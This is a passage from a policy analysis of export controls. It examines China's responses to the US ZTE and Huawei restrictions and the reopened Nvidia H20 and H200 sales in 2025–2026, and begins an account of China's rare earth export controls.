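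Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, soon after the South Korean government proposed to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. The timing supports Seoul's view that the controls were about the court ruling, although a new South Korean president was also seeking better relations with Japan. South Korea kept its investments in local suppliers.

### The denials that nobody remembers

These cases are famous because the targets reacted strongly. Historians have little reason to write about a country that was refused a computer and bought a slower one. Around the time of the Indian case, Washington also held up supercomputer sales to Israeli universities for similar nuclear reasons, but Israel did not then start a national supercomputer programme on India's scale. The Soviet Union's Eastern European allies faced the same CoCom lists as Moscow and mostly made copies of Western computers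 as part of Soviet-led programmes. CoCom members must have refused many other sales with no recorded effect.

The usual accounts also exaggerate the effects of embargoes by presenting domestic programmes as responses to foreign pressure. Engineers who build a domestic product have an incentive to describe it this way, as do the ministers who funded it and opponents of export controls. As in France and China, the programme often started earlier or had a commercial motive.

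The restrictor's aim was unclear, or at least contested, in every episode above, so these cases cannot show whether an unclear goal produced a stronger response than a clear one would have. The cases also differ in many ways besides clarity. Japan in 1941 was at war and had two years of oil, while South Korea in 2019 had a defence treaty with Japan's closest ally and a choice of suppliers.

A fair comparison would begin with a list of technology denials chosen without regard to what the targets did next. Researchers would record what the restricting side had said about each denial's purpose and duration before the target responded, because people can easily remember a vague policy as hostile once a rival has built its own industry. They would also need to know the target's earlier plans and spending, its stock of the product, and how hard the product was to replace. Countries or products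 that escaped the restriction would then show what might have happened without it, as the 18 dropped product categories did in the study of the 2007 US rule.

A list of past technology denials would need to include some with a stated end date or condition, but few had one. The two-year sanctions on India's space agency did, though they are a poor example because Russia promised to withhold the know-how. The most complete list would include every export licence that a government refused and the reasons for each refusal, but US law keeps licence applications confidential.

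## How Beijing reads the US controls

The United States attached clear terms to one of its harshest technology restrictions on China. ZTE, then China's second-largest telecoms equipment maker, had violated US sanctions by selling Iran products containing American chips. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $1.2 billion. In early 2018 American officials caught it breaking the settlement and lying about it, and in April the Commerce Department barred American suppliers from dealing with it for seven years. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and production stopped within weeks. President Trump then intervened at Xi Jinping's request, and in July the department lifted the ban after ZTE paid another fine and replaced its management.

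The ban punished a stated offence for a stated period and ended in a settlement. If targets built their own technology because a restriction's goal was unclear, the ban should have had little effect on Chinese policy.

### The lesson of 2018

In CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Gregory Allen argues that US action in April 2018 did more to shape China's chip strategy than the October 2022 controls, because it convinced Chinese leaders that Washington could cripple one of their strongest companies and that harsher moves would follow. The timing and breadth of the 2022 controls still surprised Beijing, but much of its response was already under way.

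His evidence is mostly what Chinese officials and companies did next. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper published a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners, seven of them in semiconductors. That November Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China needed its own core components to avoid "repeating this disaster". Chinese companies used government money to buy far more chips and machines than they needed, and foreign suppliers began calling these orders "non-market demand". The government also shifted its subsidies from the most profitable products to those that other countries could withhold.

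A study of the Chinese press supports the date. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) tracked terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" in 482,220 articles on science and technology that official newspapers published between 2005 and 2021. Use of these terms jumped in April 2018 and spiked again in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Before 2018 only security-focused publications used them much, but afterwards economic and general newspapers did too. Tan and colleagues interpret this spread as the leadership bringing its ministries into line, since the commerce and foreign ministries had traditionally been keener on foreign technology than the army was.

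The data end in 2021, so they cannot show whether 2018 mattered more than October 2022. They do show an earlier shift in 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that American technology companies had helped the US government spy abroad. Articles on information security multiplied, and in 2014 Xi took charge of a new group to coordinate information security policy. Chinese officials had learned that they were exposed, but they faced no new restriction whose goal could be unclear.

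Chinese planners drew a similar lesson from the ZTE ban, and its short duration did not make it harmless. To use invented numbers, suppose they had put the chance of a sudden cutoff at 2 percent a year, and the ban raised their estimate to 10 percent. The chance of at least one cutoff over ten years would then rise from about 18 percent to about 65 percent. A three-month ban can change such an estimate as much as a permanent one, because it shows that the country imposing it is able and willing to cut off supply.

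Ambiguity still played some part. The terms covered ZTE and left open what Washington might do to a company that had broken no settlement. Ending the ban was also less orderly than the terms suggest. It took a favour between presidents, and in June 2018 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have reinstated the ban, though the final law left that provision out. A Chinese official could therefore fully understand ZTE's punishment and still doubt that good behaviour would protect other companies.

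Allen's argument also bears on whether the October 2022 controls were wise. If China was going to pursue independence in chips at any cost, the United States had little to lose by tightening controls, and it made sense to try to make the effort fail. A senior US official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China "was already an eleven", though that official had an interest in believing that the controls provoked nothing new. China had already set targets for replacing imports in its 2015 Made in China 2025 programme, so the ban did not start the policy. Allen's narrower claim, that the ban turned an economic ambition into an urgent matter of national security, is better supported.

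### Huawei, a restriction without terms

The restrictions on Huawei had no comparable settlement. After the 2019 listing, the Commerce Department extended its controls in May 2020 to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. According to reports in January 2023, it had stopped granting any licences to supply the company. CSIS recounts that American officials first worried about Huawei's role in 5G networks and later about its chip design and manufacturing.

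Chinese commentary on Huawei focused more on American motives than commentary on ZTE did, at least in the articles that Tan and colleagues quote. After Huawei's listing, a Central Party School official told the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that Washington's strategic intention was to curb China's high-tech development. Segal (2019) found that officials and academics also saw US technology policy as meant to contain China, although staff turnover and contradictory tweets left them unsure what President Trump ultimately wanted. They agreed on this motive without knowing how extensive the resulting restrictions would be or how long they would last.

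The ZTE and Huawei cases suggest that US restrictions can provoke a strong Chinese reaction even when their goal is clear. The goal was clear with ZTE and unclear with Huawei, but both cases moved Chinese opinion. The comparison is imperfect because the Huawei listing came a year after the ZTE case had caused widespread alarm.

Huawei's ability to replace American technology also depended on the product. An investigation by the magazine *Caijing*, translated in *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls* (Zhang and Welch, 2023), found that more than 20 percent of the parts in Huawei's base stations, by value, came from the United States in 2020. By early 2023 Huawei could build small base stations almost entirely from Chinese parts, but its phones still needed Qualcomm chips and its computers needed processors from companies such as Intel and AMD.

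### Two accounts of one phone call

Presidents Biden and Xi spoke by phone on 2 April 2024, and each government published its own account. In the American account, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (Biden, 2024), Biden said that the United States would keep advanced technologies from undermining its security "without unduly limiting trade and investment". In the Chinese account, Xi said that Washington had adopted "a string of measures to suppress China's trade and technology development", and that China would not "sit back and watch" if it was set on "depriving China of its legitimate right to development".

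The two leaders disagreed about more than how severe the controls were. "Unduly" implies that some restriction is acceptable and that Washington will judge how much, while a right to development leaves no obvious room for any. But Xi made his warning conditional and said that China's door was open if the United States wanted to cooperate, so in public he treated the American goal as something Washington could still change.

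The Chinese account of Xi and Biden's phone call contains assurances from Biden that the American account leaves out. Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone* (2024) prints both. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Biden said that he did not want to curtail China's development or seek "decoupling", and that China's success was in the world's interest.

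Biden probably did say something of the kind, since Yellen and Sullivan had said similar things in public a year earlier. Publishing the assurance gave Beijing a promise it could quote later, but would have exposed the White House to attacks from Congress for wanting China to succeed. Because only Beijing published it, the assurance could hardly constrain Biden at home, which made it less useful as a signal.

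### Official language from 2022 to 2026

Chinese officials have used much the same vocabulary for every American restriction since October 2022.

| Date | American step | Chinese response | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Foreign ministry: "abuse of export control measures" | A promise to oppose such practices with other countries |
| April 2024 | More Chinese companies on sanctions lists | Xi: "depriving China of its legitimate right to development" | China would not "sit back and watch" |
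| May 2025 | Warning against using Huawei's AI chips | Commerce ministry: "unilateral bullying" | Firm measures if the harm continued |
| September 2025 | Entity List extended to half-owned companies | Commerce ministry: "extremely malicious in nature" | All necessary measures |
| June 2026 | Guidance on overseas units of Chinese companies | Commerce ministry: the US had "repeatedly abused export controls" | None, only a call to correct "wrong practices" |
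| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Foreign ministry: "typical economic coercion" | Countermeasures if the US persisted |

Beijing's first response was mild, partly because the Communist Party was about to hold its five-yearly congress and, as ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* suggests, nobody there wanted to draw attention to a setback. The wording has hardly changed since. In 2022 the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. In November 2026 another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, made the same accusation, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Between the two statements, the United States restricted, reopened and again restricted China's access to AI chips.

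Beijing's condemnation also does not track how much a rule changes. In June 2026 the commerce ministry complained in familiar terms about American conduct, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls...* (2026). But lawyers cited in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) said the guidance it was condemning was more a clarification than a new restriction. An observer can learn more from the ministry's threats than from its wording. The ministry threatened nothing over the guidance in June but promised countermeasures over the remote-access rule in November.

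The November statements also included a charge that was missing in 2022. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the rule would "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson did not say which commitment the rule broke, and asked Washington to return to consultation. Officials who believed that the American goal was permanent denial and could not be changed would have had little reason to expect an agreement to restrain Washington. Yet on the same day Guo accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, so the government was describing the controls as both containment and a breach of a bargain.

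Both descriptions were useful to Beijing that week. The statements came days before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen, with a trade truce expiring in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Calling the rule a breach pressured Trump to bargain it away.

Chinese officials also vary their words by audience. In November 2018 Xi said that protectionism was forcing China to "travel the road of self-reliance", but state news outlets cut the phrase "self-reliance" from their international editions. CNAS (2023) found that when China's chip industry association protested against the Dutch and Japanese controls, its Chinese text used much more indignant language than the association's own English translation. There is almost no evidence of what leaders say to one another in private. Allen, who interviewed foreign executives and officials, notes that China's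 leaders became more secretive about industrial policy after the foreign backlash against Made in China 2025.

### What Chinese analysts think Washington wants

Scholars and industry analysts publish a wider range of views, within limits that censors set. Broadly, they see the aim of the controls as permanent containment, a managed gap or bargaining, though some combine these views.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, took the first view in October 2022. He argued that Washington feared China would overtake it in total output, and that China should carry on developing because the containment measures were not a big problem. The popular industry account Semiconductor Bellwether advised chipmakers to expand production of older chips using Chinese machines and materials, while still buying from Europe and Japan. It also warned them against going back to American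 suppliers for products that the rules still allowed, which it called America's "honey trap". The warning came almost three years before the argument over whether to buy Nvidia's H20.

Wu Zihao, a former TSMC employee, accepted that the United States was trying to hold China back but thought his compatriots were deluding themselves about building a fully domestic chip industry. He estimated that even with unlimited money, China would need until 2030 to make 28-nanometre chips with entirely Chinese equipment. Chinese factories could already make more advanced 7-nanometre chips with foreign machines, so a fully domestic industry would start out behind the existing one. He recommended that China "bide our time" and boast less. Online platforms deleted his article within a day.

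The political economist Lu Feng of Peking University also wants China to start at 28 nanometres, but sees it as a foundation. His *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States* (2023) argues that Washington cannot cut China off completely because American chip companies need Chinese customers. Instead, it manages the technology gap by attacking challengers such as Huawei while letting sales to other Chinese companies continue. Lu would first remove American equipment from Chinese production lines, then other foreign equipment. Once China dominated the market for older chips, it could respond to any embargo on advanced chips by withholding the older ones. In an interview translated in Sinification's *US-China Chip War*, Lu called technology America's "nuclear weapon" and the market China's.

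His argument depends on how much American companies would lose, and he overstates those losses. He wrote that companies including Qualcomm and Nvidia earned more than 70 percent of their revenue in China, but Nvidia reported a share of about a quarter or less. Washington had also just shown, with the October 2022 controls, that it would accept substantial losses for American companies.

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known international relations scholars, also thinks the aim is narrower than cutting economic ties. In an interview reported in *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy* (Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023), he said the policy was designed to curb China's high-tech projects.

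Cui Fan, a trade professor who advises the commerce ministry, emphasizes bargaining. In an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, he wrote that Washington used to insist that export controls were a security matter and not open to negotiation. At talks in London in June 2025 it agreed to remove some of them in return for Chinese export licences. Cui recommended three rules for future talks:

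- Under a standstill, neither side would introduce new restrictions while they negotiate.
- Under a rollback, both would reduce existing ones step by step.
- Under a ratchet, neither could reverse what they had agreed.

The standstill is a response to a grievance about when the United States issued its warning about Huawei's chips. The warning came on 13 May 2025, a day after the two governments published a tariff agreement in Geneva. Cui noted that experts disagreed about whether the two governments had ever agreed to hold off on such actions during talks, and he thought the governments should settle the question explicitly.

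Cui saw Representative Moolenaar's letter of August 2025, which proposed tying the cap on exported chips to China's own best chip, as a plan to keep China dependent on American hardware while restricting its AI. Other Americans rejected Moolenaar's approach, so the letter was weak evidence of what the administration wanted. But Cui observed that Chinese officials who had hoped Washington would ease its controls lost that hope between July and August 2025 and turned to protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition. Washington had just agreed to license the H20, so Beijing became more suspicious of American goals even as the United States made a concession.

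| Analyst | What Washington wants | What China should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hu | Permanent containment | Keep growing and ignore it |
| Semiconductor Bellwether | Permanent containment, with sales as bait | Expand older chips and avoid American suppliers |
| Wu | To block a fully domestic industry | Keep using foreign machines and wait |
| Lu | A gap, limited by America's need for customers | Build a domestic chain and use the market as a threat |
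| Cui | Dependence, but open to negotiation | Negotiate limits on new restrictions |

Gu Wenjun, chief analyst at the research firm ICwise, focused more on the motives of other countries and their companies than on American motives. He argued in 2023 that Japan and the Netherlands had acted under American pressure and that their companies still wanted Chinese business. He therefore recommended that China subsidize foreign suppliers that moved enough of their production there and use the law to punish hostile ones.

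None of these analysts recommends relying on American goodwill. Their different readings of the controls mostly affect their advice on how China should treat foreign suppliers in the meantime. This fits the idea that exposure to the controls is enough to justify a domestic industry, but the sample is poor. Translators tend to choose striking articles, and a Chinese scholar who argued that the controls were temporary and that China should stop subsidizing chips would have trouble getting published.

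### Whether policy moved when the reading changed

The dates of major policies help test these statements. China invests in chips mainly through a state fund usually called the Big Fund.

| Date | Chinese policy | American action before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Big Fund, first phase: 139 billion yuan | Older controls to slow China's progress in chips |
| October 2019 | Big Fund, second phase: 204 billion yuan | ZTE ban and Huawei listing |
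| July 2020 | State Council's Document No. 8 on chips and software | Tighter rules on Huawei's suppliers |
| September 2022 | Document 79: state companies to replace foreign software | The October controls were still weeks away |
| Spring 2023 | New party commission on science and technology | October 2022 controls |
| December 2023 | Government buyers to prefer Chinese processors | Revised chip thresholds |
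| May 2024 | Big Fund, third phase: 344 billion yuan | Revised chip thresholds |
| October 2025 | Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan | H20 sales reopened, Entity List extended |

The fund grew by 47 percent after the ZTE ban and by 69 percent after the October 2022 controls, so its size does not support Allen's emphasis on 2018. Its phases also came five years apart, which suggests a schedule. The first began four years before the ZTE ban, when American controls only slowed China's progress in chips and officials raised the limits every few years. The tighter restrictions from 2018 on may have made the later phases larger, but probably did not determine their timing.

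Document No. 8 is better evidence for 2018. The State Council exempted most chip companies from import duties and profit taxes, some for as long as ten years, and said that supported companies had to import equipment "temporarily". This departed markedly from the older policy of indigenous innovation, whose meaning officials and scholars had always disputed. In 2010 the technology-policy scholar Liu Xielin told the journal *Science* that "indigenous" did not mean "developed by China alone", according to China Leadership Monitor. In October 2020 the party's Central Committee, preparing the plan for 2021–2025, made technological self-sufficiency "a strategic pillar". Xi's speech on the previous plan had linked technology to national security only once.

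Procurement followed a similar course. Document 79, which the government issued in September 2022, told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024. It cannot have been a response to the October 2022 controls, which came a month later. Guidelines issued in December 2023 continued the same policy by steering government offices away from computers with Intel and AMD processors.

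By late 2024 companies seemed to expect each new round of restrictions. By the time the United States added 140 entities to its list that December, Chinese chip firms had already moved much of their supply chain home in anticipation, according to Shine's *China's chip industry resilient amid US export controls*. Shine is state-run and has reason to play down the damage, but its account matches the earlier stockpiling. CSIS had concluded a year earlier that China's view of the United States as a supplier had changed and that the old trade was unlikely to return.

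The 2026–2030 plan helps test whether looser US controls soften Chinese policy, because the party drafted it after Washington had loosened one of them. In October 2025, three months after the United States promised to license the H20, the Central Committee still called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other fields. However, the United States had also extended the Entity List in September, so the committee was reacting to mixed signals, if it was reacting at all. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, compared the five-year plans since the 1980s. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, he found that the plans had pursued the same critical technologies for decades but had shifted from seeing technology as an opportunity to seeing threats.

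Long-term investment has therefore moved slowly and mostly in one direction, regardless of what officials said about American intentions. Purchasing decisions can change much faster. In the summer of 2025, as the hopes Cui described were fading, Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying the H20 chips that Washington had just agreed to let them buy.

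## The H20 and H200 chips: what happened when access was reopened

Washington loosened its controls on AI chips twice in 2025. In July it promised to license sales of Nvidia's H20, which it had stopped in April, and in December President Trump agreed to let Chinese companies buy the much faster H200. But Chinese regulators told companies to stop ordering the H20, and a year after Trump's decision most of the H200s that Washington had licensed still had not reached the mainland. If China is replacing American chips because it fears being cut off from them permanently, these concessions should have slowed that effort, or at least led Beijing to accept the chips.

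Reopening access to the H20 and H200 is the closest thing to a test of how a target responds when a restriction eases. The test is imperfect because Washington never eased its controls on high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking tools, and extended the Entity List in September 2025, between the two concessions.

### How far behind the two chips are

The H20 is a weak chip for training AI models but a good one for inference, which means running finished models. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed, and the H20's total processing performance (TPP) of just under 2,400 is less than half that of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Tencent still managed to train a large model on it. Inference often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data, and the H20's memory can supply about 4 terabytes a second, not far short of the H200's 4.8.

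The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. It was the most powerful AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell generation in late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Trump's approval came about a year after that. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so the H200 went from one generation behind to two in less than a year. The gap would widen in this way if the policy were permanent denial, but also if it were a fixed lag that officials had not yet updated.

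### The H20 and the "addicted" remark

American officials blocked the H20 in April 2025 out of concern that the Chinese military would use it to develop AI. On 15 July, as the administration reversed course, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that Washington would keep its three best chips from China and sell "the fourth one down". The aim was to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and to supply enough chips for Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack".

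Lutnick had described two different caps at once, a fixed lag behind American chips and a small margin over Chinese ones, which Representative Moolenaar also proposed the following month. The two rules agree only while America's fourth-best chip is slightly better than China's best. In *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, Gordon (2025) thought Chinese chipmakers might soon offer better chips than Nvidia could sell there. Washington would then have had to choose between the rules. Lutnick had made it plain that, under either rule, the purpose of the sales was to keep Chinese developers dependent.

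Beijing did not treat the reversal as a victory. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over security risks in the H20. Miller's *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas* describes an order to investigate whether the chips had "loopholes and back doors".

In August the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's statements "insulting" and had looked for ways to stop companies buying the H20. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* summarizes the report. The Cyberspace Administration told the largest technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to place new H20 orders until a national security review was over. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Both notices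 were informal, but companies had little choice because the Cyberspace Administration can impose large fines. The industry ministry joined the other two agencies in promoting Chinese chips.

The American terms were also unsettled. By late August the government had published no regulation to support its 15 percent cut of H20 revenue, and Nvidia warned investors that paying it could lead to lawsuits. Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July. Gordon reports that its finance chief, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales might reach as much as $5 billion the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded, but left those sales out of the forecast.

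### The H200, from approval to the Hong Kong warehouses

Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The January 2026 rule put the decision into effect. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Kress said the company did not know "whether any imports will be allowed into the country". The Chinese government was now keeping the chips out. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing had deliberately restricted purchases as part of its drive for self-sufficiency.

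In July 2026, Chinese officials relented a little and told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why they could not use a Chinese chip. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, which Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, put at less than half of what the companies had requested. A single large data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, each faster than an H200.

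On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal". Washington was meanwhile approving more buyers, including a unit of ZTE, the company it had nearly put out of business in 2018, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Larger deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, began in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

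Reuters reported in early November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, three times the total Beijing had reportedly planned to admit (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The second of these numbers fits Nvidia's accounts better than the first. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Based on prices in the Reuters report, an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 a year earlier. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. Even if Nvidia charged much less, it cannot have recorded 600,000 chips as sales to China in one quarter. It is very unlikely to have done so earlier either, because Kessler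 said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The chips may still belong to suppliers, or Nvidia may have billed buyers elsewhere. The Reuters report does support the narrower conclusion that far more H200s were available than Beijing would let in.

The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that shipments had stopped. Her forecast of no further sales is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia had also forecast none in August, as Stan noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), and then sold $2.4 billion. The halt is stronger evidence, but either government could have caused it. Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports. In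 Washington, Nvidia was under pressure over how its chips had reached China without licences, Huang had resigned the week before, and the remote-access rule had come out the previous day. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls the day Kress announced the halt.

That pressure has since grown. After 11 hours of questioning, Huang admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Lutnick has also agreed to testify (The National, *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the January rule still stands, and Nvidia sells China no H200s under it.

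### Why Beijing turned chips away

Observers have offered five explanations. Each has to account for both the refusal of the H20 in 2025 and the limited admission of the H200 in 2026.

| Explanation | Why refuse the H20? | Why admit some H200s? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington wanted dependence | Sales would tie developers to American software | Hard to explain, unless a small number seemed safe |
| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | It competed with Chinese chips for inference | No Chinese chip could replace it in training |
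| Fear of hidden access | The chips might have back doors | Hard to explain, since the risk was similar |
| Bargaining | Refusal might bring a better offer | A better offer had come |
| Distrust of American policy | Supply might stop again | A small purchase commits China to little |

The 2026 decisions best fit a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and save the H200 for training, where Chinese chips still fell short. The H20 was mainly useful for inference, so in 2025 it would have taken customers from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers in the market they were best able to serve. Feng cites analysts who called the July easing a "middle-ground solution" that relieved a shortage while Chinese chipmakers caught up. A government could follow this policy even if it trusted Washington completely, since many governments protect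 young industries from competitors in friendly countries.

Reuters found that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that needs no American licence and would presumably compete with Chinese chips for inference work. Reuters reported orders, not deliveries, but if Beijing lets the cards in, protecting Chinese chipmakers will look like a weaker motive.

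Beijing's suspicion that Washington wanted China to be dependent is difficult to distinguish from a wish to protect domestic suppliers, because chip sales create dependence by taking customers from those suppliers. Lutnick's remark and the reported reaction to it are the best evidence that suspicion mattered. The 2026 approvals fit that explanation poorly, because Beijing first let the chips go to the developers who train leading models, the ones an American official would most want to tie to American technology. Beijing may have judged that limiting the number of chips and running inference on Chinese processors would keep dependence from spreading.

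Chinese fears of hidden access had some basis. Gordon notes that Americans had discussed putting back doors and kill switches into Nvidia's chips to combat smuggling, though Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. These fears may explain why officials pressed government-affiliated companies hardest in August 2025, since those companies hold the most sensitive data. But if Chinese regulators believed the chips could spy on users or shut down on command, they would hardly have let ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have them a year later, unless the review had reassured them.

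The case that Beijing was bargaining rests mostly on the order of events. Beijing turned down the H20, and within months Washington offered the H200, which has more than six times the performance. That would have given Beijing a reason to keep refusing. But AsiaOne links the H200 decision to Huang's lobbying and the summit, and there is no evidence that the refusal caused it. Beijing also kept the H200 out after it was offered. If it was bargaining, it must have been holding out for something else, such as Blackwell chips or high-bandwidth memory.

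Chinese distrust of American policy is easy to understand, since within four months in 2025 Washington stopped H20 sales and then promised to restart them. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research institute under China's commerce ministry, described the pattern in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026): "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses." Global Times is a state newspaper and chose experts who support the government's case, but the dates of the American decisions support his description.

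Distrust alone should have made China buy faster, however. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working after a licence lapses, and Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign tools in 2023 for the same reason. Chen Jing, a technology analyst quoted in the same article, estimated that the H20 and H200 chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. More H200s would have lengthened that period. Distrust explains why Beijing would not plan its AI industry around American chips, but the wish to protect Chinese chipmakers is also needed to explain why it left so many outside the border. While developers work with Nvidia's software, they are not adapting their programs to Huawei's chips.

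The most plausible reading is that Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry whatever Washington offered, and that its experience since 2018 made it want one urgently. By 2025 much of the money was already committed, so a concession was unlikely to stop projects under way.

### What happened when an official stated the goal

Beijing's response hardened after Lutnick's remark removed ambiguity about the aim of the H20 sales. Until then, a Chinese official could have read the sales as a bargaining move in the trade talks, a step towards a stable lag, or a favour to Nvidia. Lutnick, a member of the American cabinet, named dependence as the aim and compared the customers to addicts. People who worry about goal ambiguity usually assume that a clear statement would calm the target, and this case is evidence against that assumption.

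Clarifying the goal of a restriction helps only if the target can accept that goal. Loosening the chip restrictions reassured China less than it might have without an explanation, because the explanation supported a suspicious reading of the concession. Chinese officials had not visibly responded to Janet Yellen's assurances in 2023, but they reportedly believed Lutnick. This fits the idea that hostile statements are more revealing than friendly ones, although Lutnick was speaking to Americans who thought the sale too generous, so he had reason to make it sound cunning.

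It is uncertain how much Lutnick's remark affected Beijing's response. The *Financial Times* report described private deliberations, and an official who wanted to protect Huawei might have preferred to cite an American insult. Beijing also learned little from the remark. Huang was already arguing in public that American technology should become the global standard, and David Sacks, the White House adviser, had defended chip sales as a way to slow Chinese substitution. The dispute over back doors and the 15 percent payment arose within a few weeks of the interview, so their effects are hard to separate from the remark's. Beijing held back the H200 for most of 2026, long after the interview, and the reported reasons were self-sufficiency and cybersecurity. Lutnick probably made the response faster and sharper and gave officials who already opposed the purchases a good argument, but Beijing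 might well have discouraged the purchases anyway.

### Chinese companies wanted the chips

Chinese technology companies behaved differently from their government, asking for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing was reportedly willing to admit. When they could not get enough through official channels, some turned to intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. By then, servers with Blackwell chips, which American law bars from China without a licence, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. The RTX Pro orders had a list price of more than $35 billion, over fourteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter of 2026.

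Chinese companies and their government face different incentives. ByteDance gets the whole benefit of a faster chip but bears only a small part of the harm if China as a whole becomes dependent on Nvidia. It also gains little when Huawei improves by serving more customers. A government that cares about both dependence and Huawei's progress has reason to stop purchases that each company wants to make. In the economic model by Clayton and his colleagues, governments discourage their companies from using a dominant country's product for much the same reason.

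Chinese companies' orders suggest that China had little fear of another cutoff, while its regulators' notices suggest that a cutoff was its main fear. Even the orders are ambiguous, because a buyer who expects to lose access will order as much as one who expects to keep it. American officials who want to know whether a concession has reassured China need to look separately at what companies order, what regulators allow, and what the state spends on its own chip industry.

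The companies also influenced the government. Beijing began to let in some H200s in July 2026, although Washington's terms had barely changed since January. Soaring demand for AI processors helped persuade the authorities, according to sources cited by The Information and reported in The Straits Times. Chinese developers were struggling to find enough computing power to train and run their models, and their need for chips seems to have influenced Beijing more than any American assurance did.

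## China's own technology controls and how others read them

China also restricts exports, and its customers, like Chinese planners facing chip controls, have to guess how long a shortage will last and decide whether to pay for a replacement. Beijing's strongest controls cover rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for electronics, medical equipment and the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. China produces about 61 percent of the world's supply and processes 92 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Human Progress, a commentary website.

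### The halt that Beijing denied

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese Coast Guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later, Japanese companies began to report that rare earths they had ordered were not leaving Chinese ports. Wang, Cook and Teixeira write in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that Japan released the captain on 25 September and that some shipments resumed a few days later, though delays continued into November.

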